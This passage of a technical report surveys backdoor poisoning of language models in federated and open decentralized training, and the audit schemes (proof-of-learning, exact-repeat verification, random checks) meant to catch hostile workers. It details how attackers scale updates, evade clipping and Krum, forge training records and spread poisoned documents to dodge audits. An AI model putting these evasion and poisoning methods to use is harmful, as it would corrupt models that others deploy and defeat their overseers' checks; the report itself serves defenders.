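Robust aggregation and checks between stages offer little protection against backdoors, so a coordinator needs to know how easily a single hostile worker could plant one in a large language model. Federated learning researchers have studied backdoors since 2018, but mostly in models thousands of times smaller than the largest trained in open runs. Most experiments on models with billions of parameters involve a single operator who trains on poisoned text, or a group that fine-tunes a finished model.

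### Backdoors in small federated models

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, introduced an attack called model replacement. The attacker starts from the shared weights w and trains a backdoored model x on a mixture of ordinary and poisoned examples. In a run of 20 workers with equal weight, it then sends

20(x − w)

instead of its true update, x − w (new weights minus old, as in FedAvg). Averaging divides this by 20, so the shared model becomes x plus one-twentieth of the sum of the honest updates. Late in training the honest updates mostly cancel out, and the result is close to x. The attacker doesn't need to know what the other workers send.

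Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters and a word predictor with 10 million. The word predictor trained on posts from about 80,000 Reddit users, 100 of them in each round. One backdoor made it complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A single hostile update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing normal accuracy. In a longer attack, an attacker who controlled 0.01% of the users, about eight, averaged a 50% success rate. An attacker who poisoned only the data needed 2.5% of the users, about 2,000, for a similar effect, although the paper's introduction gives the number as 400.

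The backdoors faded as honest training continued. Those planted in the first rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last. Backdoors with rare trigger phrases also lasted longer than those with common ones. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, made up 94% of the word predictor's weights, and each user's training changed embeddings only for words in that user's posts. The embeddings of rare words therefore stayed as the attacker had left them. Embeddings are a much smaller part of a large language model, so a rare trigger may protect a backdoor less there. A later attack, *Neurotoxin*, was designed to make backdoors last longer.

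*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, written mostly by researchers at Google, was a reply to this work. Its test model was a five-layer network that read digits written by 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round. The attacker wanted the network to read certain people's sevens as ones. With one attacker in every round, limiting updates to a length of 3 stopped the attack with almost no loss of accuracy. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but it worked when the server also added a little random noise.

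This result looks encouraging for an open run, since one attacker in 30 is close to one in 20, but it held up less well on text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) repeated the experiment with other data. With clipping alone, backdoors still worked 60% to 70% of the time in a model trained on Reddit comments, and 43% of the time in one that judged the sentiment of tweets. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had also found that some trigger sentences still worked despite clipping and noise when 5% of the workers in a round were hostile.

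Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, made backdoors harder to correct by choosing inputs that honest workers rarely have. In one task, the attacker labeled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and the standard training set contained no such photographs. To get past clipping, the attacker pulled its model back towards the shared weights whenever it moved beyond the limit. Carefully tuned versions of this attack got past clipping, Krum, MultiKrum and a geometric median. Krum could even help the attacker by discarding every honest update and keeping the backdoored one.

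Krum also never chose the honest workers with correctly labeled photographs of Southwest planes, because their updates looked unusual. An open run can avoid much of this unfairness by giving its workers IID data. But rare inputs remain a problem, because a trigger phrase that the attacker invents appears in nobody else's text.

Wang and colleagues also proved that if slight changes to a network's input can fool it, a small change to its weights can give it a backdoor. Their proof requires a layer at least as wide as the number of examples whose outputs the attacker wants to control or preserve. The layers of a language model are thousands of numbers wide, while its training text has billions or trillions of tokens, so the proof does not cover pretraining.

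These studies used image classifiers with at most 18 layers and LSTMs, an older type of text model. A 72-billion-parameter model is 7,200 times the size of the word predictor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked. Later work has not closed this gap in size. *BackFed*, the 2025 benchmark, still includes a next-word task with nearly the same sentence about pasta from Astoria that they used.

A larger model could be easier or harder to poison. It can learn a pattern from fewer examples, which helps the attacker, but it also trains on far more clean text, which might dilute or erase the pattern. Experiments on small models cannot show which effect is stronger.

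### How much poisoned text a language model needs

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training text. If an attack's success depends on that percentage, attacks become harder as models grow, because larger models train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

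The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models in all, three for each of 24 combinations of settings.

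The researchers measured success by comparing the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger. An increase above 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

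In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned samples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But when poisoned samples filled a large part of a batch, the model needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text, and a batch dense with poisoned samples uses up many of them in one step.

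Fine-tuning gave a similar result. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned samples to learn the German backdoor, whether the dataset had 1,000 samples or 100,000. Lower learning rates increased the number needed. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, attacks worked best when the poisoned samples were spread evenly through training. A worker that takes part in every round of an open run could easily spread them this way.

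Both pretraining backdoors are simple, and the team chose them partly because they are easy to measure during training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is hard to measure at that stage, because a model without safety training will often continue a harmful text with or without the trigger. A validator in an open run therefore could not detect such a backdoor, even if it knew the trigger, until someone had given the model safety training.

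The experiments stop at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. A 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens would be 5.5 times as large, with 4.2 times as much text. These increases are smaller than the roughly twentyfold range tested, so a few hundred poisoned documents is a reasonable estimate of the number needed to backdoor such a model, at least for backdoors this simple.

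### Whether the poison survives later training

Developers usually train a pretrained model further before people use it as a chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example conversations, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of better and worse answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured how much poison survives both. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and poisoned 0.1% of the text in one of four ways:

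| What the poison taught the model | Trigger needed? | Effect after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Persisted, for up to 100% of prompts with the trigger |
| Repeat the user's prompt, which may contain secrets | Yes | Persisted, and was stronger in larger models |
| Favour one product, or state a false comparison as fact | No | Persisted |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |

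The gibberish backdoor also persisted when only 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens, was poisoned. At 100,000 tokens, the effect was no longer clear. These figures fit well with those of Souly and colleagues, whose attack succeeded with about 420,000 poisoned tokens and failed with about 168,000.

Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch run. The backdoor's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each further reduction took longer than the last.

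Later training that targets the unwanted behaviour works better. The same team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on German questions with English answers, and the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, who knew that the unwanted behaviour was answering in German. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples could produce a success rate above 90%, but later DPO on clean data deactivated the backdoor in models of three sizes.

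Other evidence is less reassuring. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors in Anthropic's Claude models survived standard safety training, especially in the larger models. The pipeline backdoor of Ersoy and colleagues also survived safety training. In both cases the attacker inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning. The pretraining studies have not yet produced a lasting backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues warn that their models may have been too weak to learn one, since the models often produced nonsense when given the trigger.

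Organizers of an open run who publish the pretrained model cannot rely on later training to remove a backdoor, because some people will use the model as it is and others will fine-tune it for purposes unrelated to safety.

### Attacks on shared fine-tuning

In two recent studies, several parties fine-tune a language model together, which is closer to federated learning. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) simulated 16 organisations fine-tuning chat models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each organisation kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. There was no coordinator. After each round, every organisation averaged its adapter with those of three neighbours.

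One hostile participant trained its adapter to refuse any request that contained a trigger word. After 24 rounds, its neighbours were refusing 48% to 63% of such requests on average, depending on the model and dataset, though they had never trained on a poisoned example. These rates are high partly because each neighbour averaged only four adapters, so the attacker supplied a quarter of the result, whereas it would supply a twentieth in the run of 20. In the test that the team followed most closely, the neighbours behaved normally for about ten rounds before the refusal rate rose sharply.

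The team's defence, CHORUS, judges an adapter by its behaviour. In one test, each neighbour prompts the adapter with an example in which an arbitrary word leads to a refusal, then counts how often the adapter copies the example. Backdoored adapters copy it more readily, and the neighbours reject an adapter by majority vote. The other test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. For a candidate sentence y and a model θ, it computes

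M(θ, y) = L(y after an example that contains y) − L(y after an ordinary example)

where L is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token of y. Seeing y in an example makes an honest model much more likely to write it. A model that has memorised y was already likely to write it, so the example makes little difference. In one case the neighbour's own adapter scored 1.07 and the attacker's −0.08, a ratio of −0.07. The neighbour rejects any adapter with a ratio below 0.1.

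In the main experiments, the two tests together caught every backdoored adapter and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones. The backdoor's success rate fell to 2.2% or less, but training took three to four times as long. Another method, which compares adapters' weights with one another, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

CHORUS would need major changes to work in pretraining. Both tests check for refusals, so they would miss a backdoor that did something else. They also require a model that can follow examples in its prompt, which models cannot do reliably early in pretraining.

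Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, attacked a much larger model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters. Eight simulated government agencies fine-tuned it on different specialist data, and one of them tried to plant a backdoor. Under FedAvg and two other standard algorithms, the backdoor's success rate approached 90% within 40 rounds. Under FLock, where validators put up a deposit and score the participants' work, the rate stayed near zero for all 200 rounds.

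This is better evidence for the danger than for the defence. The attacker designed the backdoor to leave ordinary test scores unchanged, and Cheng and colleagues do not explain how the validators recognised it. Some of the researchers work for FLock.io, the company behind the system. The 68% reduction in attack success that the paper's abstract reports comes from a separate test with adversarial prompts, not from the backdoor experiment. *Ghost in the Cloud*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, describes another attack on language models that several parties train together.

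### One hostile worker in a pretraining run

| Study | Largest model | Kind of training | What the attacker corrupts | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | 10 million parameters | Federated learning | Updates | As little as one update in one round |
| Wang and colleagues | 11-layer image classifier | Federated learning | Data or updates | From 0.5% of workers |
| Zhang and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | Pretraining by one operator | Data | 0.001% to 0.1% of tokens |
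| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion parameters | Pretraining by one operator | Data | 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model |
| Biswas and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | Shared fine-tuning of adapters | Mainly data | One participant in 16 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 72 billion parameters | Shared fine-tuning of adapters | Updates | One participant in eight |
| Imagined open run | 72 billion parameters | Pretraining with DiLoCo | Data or updates | One worker in 20 |

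None of the studies matches the last row, so a coordinator has to infer what they imply for it. If the imagined run trains on 1.1 trillion tokens, the hostile worker handles 55 billion of them. The 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues total 420,000 tokens, or about 0.0008% of that share. If each document had 1,000 tokens, they would make up about 0.0005%. The worker therefore handles far more text than the attack needs.

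Averaging the workers' updates would not necessarily make the poison weaker than it would be in a single operator's training run. Suppose each of the 20 workers processes a batch of 1,000 passages per step. One poisoned passage makes up 1/1,000 of the hostile worker's batch, and averaging reduces its weight to 1/20,000. It would have the same weight if a single operator trained on all 20,000 passages at once. This is only an approximation for DiLoCo, where workers take many steps before they average, but it suggests that single-operator results are a sensible starting point.

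The approximation fails if the worker puts all its poison into one round. Its own copy of the model soon learns the backdoor, after which more poisoned text adds nothing, and averaging then keeps only a twentieth of the change. The worker would do better to spread the documents out. Over 128 rounds, 250 documents is about two per round, among some 430 million tokens of ordinary text. Each update would then have a normal length and direction, so neither clipping nor Krum should stop it.

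A worker that writes its updates directly is at least as dangerous as one that poisons its text, since it could always send the update that the poisoned text would have produced. Clipping does remove its greatest advantage, which is the ability to multiply an update by 20 and replace the model in one round. But the worker can still devote every update to the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor requires a change to the weights that fits within the clipping limit, and in each round the worker sends whatever part of the change is still missing. With plain averaging, and if honest training undoes none of it, the shared model will have made

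1 − 0.95ʳ

of the change after r rounds. That is 5% after one round, 40% after ten and 90% after 45. A phone in Google's keyboard training would rarely take part in enough rounds to get that far, but a worker in an open run may take part in all of them.

Honest training would undo some of the change, but the main unknown is how much. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors inserted early in training faded quickly, but their attacker acted only once. Souly and colleagues found that the stage of pretraining made little difference to how easily Pythia learned a backdoor, though they held the learning rate constant to test this. Neither result shows what happens when one worker keeps adding to a backdoor while 19 others train on clean text for hundreds of steps per round.

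The missing experiment is a DiLoCo pretraining run that starts from random weights and includes a hostile worker in every round. It should compare a worker that swaps some of its text for poisoned documents to one that writes its updates directly, with and without clipping. It should also measure the backdoor at the end of pretraining, after more training on clean text, and after SFT and DPO. The model could be as small as the smallest in the study by Souly and colleagues, which had 600 million parameters, 60 times as many as Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor.

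Until someone runs this experiment, a coordinator should assume that one worker in 20 can plant a simple backdoor. Some attackers would not need to join the run, because they could put poisoned documents on the web for the coordinator to collect. Zhang and colleagues calculate that someone who edited Wikipedia at the right moments could control up to 0.27% of a typical pretraining dataset. Checking workers does not prevent this, and any company that trains on web text faces the same risk. The coordinator can do more about a worker that swaps out its assigned text, because it can check whether the worker's update came from training on that text.

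## Checking that the assigned training was done

In an open run on public text, the coordinator, or anyone else with the hardware, can repeat a worker's training and compare the results. A server that uses federated learning to train a phone keyboard can't do this because it doesn't have the phone's text. This difference helps the defender more than any other between the two settings.

Repeating all the training would double the computation, so an auditor has to choose which parts to repeat. It also has to decide how close a match to require, since two honest machines rarely produce identical results. BTARD dealt with both problems for single gradients. A DiLoCo update is harder to check because it covers hundreds of steps, over which small numerical differences grow.

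### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that whoever trains a model should keep a record from which others can repeat parts of the work. They wanted it to settle disputes over who trained a model, and to let a model's owner check the work of machines it does not control. The record contains

- the weights at every s-th step (checkpoints);
- a list of the examples used in each step, in order;
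- a signature of those examples, so that the trainer cannot substitute others later;
- the settings, such as the optimizer and the learning rate.

The verifier then

1. tests whether the first weights are random in the way the trainer claims, or asks for a record of where they came from;
2. measures the distance from each checkpoint to the next, and picks the Q largest jumps in each pass through the data;
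3. loads the checkpoint before each of these jumps, checks the signatures and repeats the s steps;
4. accepts the segment if ‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ, where W is the checkpoint in the record and W′ is the verifier's own result.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest jumps between checkpoints because the jumps in honest training tend to be small, while a forger who joins unrelated checkpoints leaves a large jump somewhere.

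The threshold δ has to exceed the differences between honest repeats but stay well below the distance between two independently trained models. The team measured both with ResNet-20, a small image classifier. When they repeated one step at a time, the error was 0.1% of the distance between independent models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps from the same start, it was 95.5%, so the two results differed almost as much as unrelated models do. The verifier therefore has to repeat the training in short segments. Software settings that force deterministic operations reduced the error over the full run only to 57%, and made training slower and the model less accurate.

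An open run can skip the test of the first weights, because every round starts from weights that the coordinator published. Storing and transferring checkpoints is harder. With AdamW's two running averages, one checkpoint of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 864 gigabytes at four bytes per number. A worker that saved one every 50 steps would have to keep 8.6 terabytes per 500-step round until the auditor chose what to check. The auditor would then need almost two hours to download one checkpoint at a gigabit per second. If workers reset their optimizer state every round, as in FedOpt, an auditor checking a round's first segment would need to download only the weights it has to compare.

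### How forgers passed the test

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as training. They analysed one kind of forgery, which works backwards from the finished model, and tested others, but did not prove the claim in general. They assumed a forger who already has the finished weights and wants credit for training them.

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first successful forgeries. The forger invents checkpoints so closely spaced that each lies within the verifier's tolerance, δ, of the next. It then alters the training images slightly until a training step on them hardly moves the model. When the verifier repeats the steps, its result stays near the starting checkpoint and therefore within δ of the following one. On CIFAR10, forged records of between 1,000 and 6,000 steps could pass and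 took less time to produce than 78,000 steps of honest training. Zhang and colleagues point out that the method fails if the verifier already knows the training data.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that the attack also failed when the verifier used shorter segments and a smaller δ. They replaced it with two simpler attacks. In the first, the forger does no training. It again spaces the checkpoints closely, but declares a learning rate near zero and leaves the data unaltered. The claimed step and the verifier's repeat of it are then both tiny, so they differ by less than δ even if the verifier checks every segment. In the second, the forger carries out Q large, genuine updates in each pass through the data and invents the rest, because the verifier checks only the largest.

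| Forgery | What it depends on | Whether an open run can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data (Zhang and colleagues) | The trainer supplies the data, and the verifier has not seen it | Yes, because the coordinator assigns the data |
| Near-zero learning rate (Fang and colleagues) | The trainer declares the learning rate, and δ is fixed | Yes, if the coordinator sets the learning rate |
| A few genuine updates (Fang and colleagues) | The trainer can predict which segments the verifier will check | Yes, if the auditor chooses at random after the worker has committed to its results |

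To commit, the worker publishes a hash of each checkpoint before it learns which segments the auditor will repeat. Fang and colleagues recommend commitments for the data too, as well as timestamps so that nobody can copy an existing record and claim it as their own. They also propose a threshold that shrinks with the update. If g is the claimed change over a segment and g′ is the repeated one, the verifier accepts when

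‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this rule stopped every forgery known at the time. Fang and colleagues proved that each step has a tightest workable threshold, but nobody knows how to calculate it. They concluded that no one can yet prove any version of proof-of-learning secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists robustness to attack and scaling to large models as unsolved.

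A threshold that catches forgers may still be too loose to stop poisoning. A hostile worker in an open run has no finished model to match and can submit any harmful result within the threshold. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) explains that the test shows only that a checkpoint is plausible, not that the stated computation produced it. With α = 1, the rule guarantees only that the claimed change and the change found by repeating the training are less than 60 degrees apart, so an attacker can still deviate substantially from the assigned training.

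With α = 0.01, a hostile worker has much less room to cheat. Suppose a round has ten segments of equal length, and the worker shifts each by 1% of that length, always in the same direction. The shifts then total 0.1 segment lengths. If the honest movements in the ten segments are at right angles to one another, the round's update is √10, or about 3.2, segment lengths, so the total shift is 3.2% of the update. Over 128 rounds, the shifts add up to about four full updates in a direction the worker chose, which may be enough for a backdoor. This estimate ignores how later training steps react to the shift, but it shows why the threshold has to be tight.

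### Why honest repeats differ

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can affect the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trace the differences between graphics processors' results to this effect. A processor divides each large sum among thousands of threads, and models with different numbers of cores divide it differently. Memory delays can also change the order of addition. With the same software and fixed settings, processors of one type gave identical results, but processors of different types did not. An open run that accepts only one type of processor could therefore make its checks nearly exact. A worker with eight such processors would also have to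 combine their results in a fixed order.

An auditor can tolerate small differences, as proof-of-learning does, or try to remove them. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* favours removing them. It argues that approximate fingerprints can work for checking a model's answers but fail for training, because small differences grow into large ones.

### Exact repeats and dispute resolution

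*Verde* (2025) describes Gensyn's system, which has two parts. The first is RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every kind of hardware, so that honest machines produce identical bits. The second is a procedure for settling disputes. Several workers do the same job, and if their results differ, a referee compares the hashes of their checkpoints by binary search. For a 500-step round, nine comparisons are enough to find the first step on which two workers disagree. A second search finds the first operation within that step that gave different results. The referee then runs only that operation, so it needs very little computing power.

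The procedure identifies the liar as long as one of the workers is honest. But at least two workers have to do every job, so a given amount of hardware can do at most half as much training. *Verde* also warns that workers may share a fault, for example if they rent from the same data centre, and leaves payments for honest work to later research. Its designers had not yet built a referee that could run on a blockchain. Work on the operators has continued. A poster by Arun, St Arnaud and colleagues (2026), *Verification of Machine Learning Programs via Bitwise-Reproducible Operators*, won an award at a leading security conference in May 2026.

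Srivastava and colleagues get the trainer's and auditor's results to match exactly without controlling the order of additions. The trainer computes each layer at a higher precision than the model needs, then rounds the result, which usually removes any difference between two processors' results. Occasionally the true value is so close to a rounding boundary that one machine rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor copies those choices. The method gave identical weights on three types of Nvidia processor, for a 23-million-parameter ResNet-50 and a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 language model. The auditor needed only about 20 to 25 corrections per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

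A dishonest trainer could falsify the log, but only for values already close to a boundary, so it could choose only among nearly identical models. The size of the log is a greater obstacle. Training GPT-2 produced 18 megabytes of compressed log for a step on 512 tokens. At that rate, a worker that trained even this small model on 430 million tokens in a round would need to store 15 terabytes. Since the auditor uses almost none of those entries, Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict which ones matter.

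### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a certificate that a computation followed its specification. The verifier can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing any private data. In an open run, such proofs would remove the need for tolerances, trusted auditors and random sampling.

Proving that training was done still takes far too long. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step of a 10-million-parameter image classifier on 16 images, while their own method trains and audits a comparable step in six seconds. At 22 minutes per step, the 64,000 steps in the main DiLoCo experiment would take 2.7 years, even for a model this small. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 15 minutes of extra work to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model produced a single token, which involves no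 training.

### Three audit systems from 2026

Recent systems allow for slight differences in results and check a random sample. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. Before the job starts, honest machines with different processors run the same training to show how far their gradients normally differ. The company then trains the model and commits to checkpoints at fixed intervals. After the company has committed, a random draw selects the intervals that a committee will repeat. If the committee finds differences outside the normal range, the company forfeits a deposit.

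OVIG compares gradients because later operations, such as clipping, can hide a deviation before it reaches the weights. It checks the whole distribution of differences because a single distance could hide a large change to a few entries. In tests on language, image and diffusion models, it stopped all five kinds of attack, including skipped data, stale updates and an attacker who knew the limits and altered the gradient as much as those limits allowed. With fixed settings, it rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest intervals. On a Qwen3 language model, checkpoints every 2,000 steps worked as well as checkpoints at every step and needed 1,996 times less storage. Auditing added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the calibration runs.

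An interval of 2,000 steps is longer than a typical DiLoCo round, so workers might not need to save checkpoints within a round. But OVIG's tests covered only fine-tuning, and honest gradients differed most early in training, which in pretraining starts from random weights. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer state. DiLoCo's workers keep that state private for the whole run, so a coordinator would have to close this gap. It could require each worker to commit to its optimizer state at the end of a round and start the next round from the same state. A worker that invented a state would then have to falsify at least one segment, which an audit might find.

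In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) combined random repeats with a statistical test that needs less compute. The verifier trains a reference model, summarizes its gradients at each step with figures such as their average size and spread, and compares those figures with the ones the trainer submits. They tested this on 2,700 training runs of three small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Together the two checks achieved F1 scores between 0.91 and 0.98 (a measure that combines the share of cheats caught with the share of accusations that are correct) and rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs.

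Most of that accuracy came from the repeats. If an attacker reverses the signs of a share r of the gradient's entries, the most useful statistic falls to (1 − 2r)² of its normal value. That is 64% for r = 10%, which is easy to detect, but 96% for r = 1%. SENTINEL also missed workers that reversed 1% of the signs. None of the statistical tests that Nguyen and colleagues tried could detect a cheat that copied its statistics from a genuine run. The repeats took less than 1.5 seconds per run, while the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model once, mainly because of the reference run. An open training run could leave out the reference run and lose little accuracy.

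The third system, from *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026), uses a trusted execution environment to check that a company added the random noise that differentially private training requires to protect individuals' data. An ordinary graphics processor computes the gradients. The trusted environment, on the server's main processor, holds the weights and optimizer state, adds the noise and recomputes randomly chosen gradients. This arrangement added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time on language tasks. Running everything inside the trusted environment took 8.0 to 9.2 times as long as ordinary training.

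Ge and colleagues consider attacks that exploit the tolerance itself. Their auditor rejects large differences, accepts small ones, and keeps a running total of those it accepts. A worker that stays just inside the limit every time therefore eventually uses up its total allowance. A similar running total would help against the slow drift calculated earlier for a 1% threshold.

| Method | Largest or main test | Cost |
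|---|---|---|
| Rounding logs (Srivastava and colleagues) | GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the training time, plus the auditor's work |
| Zero-knowledge proof (cited by Srivastava and colleagues) | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 22 minutes per step |
| OVIG | Qwen3 language model, fine-tuning only | 14.3% more computation |
| SciCheck | Networks with up to 500,000 parameters | 1.5 to 2.3 times one training run |
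| Trusted environment with random checks (Ge and colleagues) | Language models, differentially private training | 4.4% to 14.9% more time |

### Trusted hardware in an open run

A trusted execution environment that holds the optimizer state would prevent a worker from inventing that state, because the worker could not write to it. But a 72-billion-parameter model would need 864 gigabytes of protected memory for its weights and optimizer state. Jin and colleagues avoid this requirement by dividing the work into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The trainer records the activations and gradients that cross the edges of each block, along with the weights and optimizer state at its start and end. The trusted environment later repeats only the blocks that the customer selects. This would suit a run that splits the model into stages, since the workers already exchange the activations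 and gradients at the edges of their stages. It would also take much less computation than having each worker duplicate all of its neighbour's work.

The newest graphics processors can run all of training in protected mode. According to Ge and colleagues, Nvidia's B200 fully supports this, the older H100 and H200 slow down considerably, and the A100 and RTX 4090 have no support. Covenant-72B required B200s, so a similar run could require proof from the hardware that each worker ran the approved program, but this would exclude volunteers with consumer cards. Srivastava and colleagues warn that the customer loses every guarantee if an attacker extracts the secret key from a single processor. In an open run, the machine's owner may be the person with the most to gain from extracting the key.

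### How many segments to check

Suppose a worker falsifies a share f of its segments and the auditor repeats k of them, chosen at random after the worker has committed to all its results. If the auditor recognises a false segment whenever it picks one, the chance of catching the worker is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

because each pick misses with probability 1 − f. Nguyen and colleagues derived the same formula for SciCheck, and their measurements roughly agreed with it.

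| Share of segments falsified | Caught with 22 checks | Caught with 50 checks | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 4 |
| 10% | 90% | 99.5% | 22 |
| 1% | 20% | 39% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 5% | 2,302 |

The formula does not include the size of the run, so 22 checks are enough to catch someone who cheats on a tenth of the work, whether the run has 1,000 segments or a million. But 50 checks will probably miss a single false segment among 1,000.

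In the imagined run, a round of 500 steps could be divided into ten segments of 50 steps. If the coordinator reran one segment per worker in every round, the run would need 10% more computing power, equivalent to two extra workers. A free-rider that skipped half its segments would have less than a 1% chance of going undetected for seven rounds.

A worker that wants to plant a backdoor has a harder choice than the poisoning experiments suggest. If it spreads 250 poisoned documents over 128 rounds, about two segments in each round are false, and the auditor has a 20% chance per round of picking one of them. The worker then has an 11% chance of getting through ten rounds undetected, and by that point it has used about 20 documents. It would do better to put 25 documents into one segment in each of ten rounds, which gives it a 35% chance of never being caught. Concentrating the poisoned documents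 this way may make them less effective, but the risk is still too high for a coordinator to ignore.

These figures assume that the auditor can notice one swapped document. A document of 1,680 tokens is about 0.004% of the text in one of these segments. An exact comparison would reveal the swap, but the difference might well fall within a tolerance that allows for different hardware. Reproducible operators therefore help more against backdoors than against free-riders, who leave out far more of the work.

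The auditor must also keep its choices unpredictable. If it announces a fixed number of checks for the whole run and the worker can count them, the worker can cheat safely after the last one. The auditor can avoid this by making a new decision in every round about whether to check.

### What audits deter and what they miss

Random checks work best against people who cheat for money. Skipping a segment saves the worker the cost of computing it. If the auditor has a 10% chance of picking that segment, a deposit worth more than ten times that cost means skipping loses money on average. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds a system on this reasoning. It aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than to catch every cheat, using random seeds that the system assigns and random checks of the training stages. The share of computation used for checking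 falls as training gets longer.

The same reasoning applies to auditors. If nearly everyone is honest, an auditor can approve everything without looking and will rarely be wrong. Zhao and colleagues counter this by planting flags for auditors to find, so that careful checking earns a reward even when nobody cheats. Auditors may also collude with the workers they check. If two of the 20 workers are hostile and each worker's auditor is chosen at random from the other 19, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will audit the other. Requiring two auditors per check would prevent this pair from approving its own false work.

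Deposits do little to deter a saboteur who is willing to lose the money. This attacker may need only one false segment, and audits rarely find just one, as the table shows. Clipping still limits what that segment can do. Signals that take less compute than audits, such as scores based on the loss or the similarity tests in Psyche (another system for open runs), can help the coordinator decide which workers to check more often, but they don't prove that a worker completed its assigned steps.

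An audit also covers only what the coordinator has fixed in advance. If workers can choose the order of their batches, they may be able to steer the model even if they use only approved text and do the arithmetic correctly. The coordinator should therefore set the batch order, the random seeds and the learning rate itself.

An audit also cannot detect harmful text in the approved dataset, such as poisoned web pages that the coordinator has collected. The auditor will repeat the work on the same pages and get the same backdoored update, so the check will pass. The coordinator has to look for such pages before it assigns any text.

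## Scoring contributions and finding free-riders

Examining a worker's update takes much less computation than repeating the training behind it. The coordinator can look for signs that the update didn't come from training, or measure how much it improves the model. If workers are paid, the coordinator needs a measure like this anyway to decide how much each has earned.

### How free-riders imitate training

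Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, were the first to study this kind of cheating, by workers that have no data or want to save computing time. The crudest free-rider sends zeros, which amounts to returning the shared model unchanged, and any server can spot that. Random numbers between −R and R look more plausible if the free-rider knows how large honest updates usually are. A better imitation uses the shared model's own history. With wₜ for the shared weights at the start of round t, the free-rider sends

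wₜ₋₁ − wₜ

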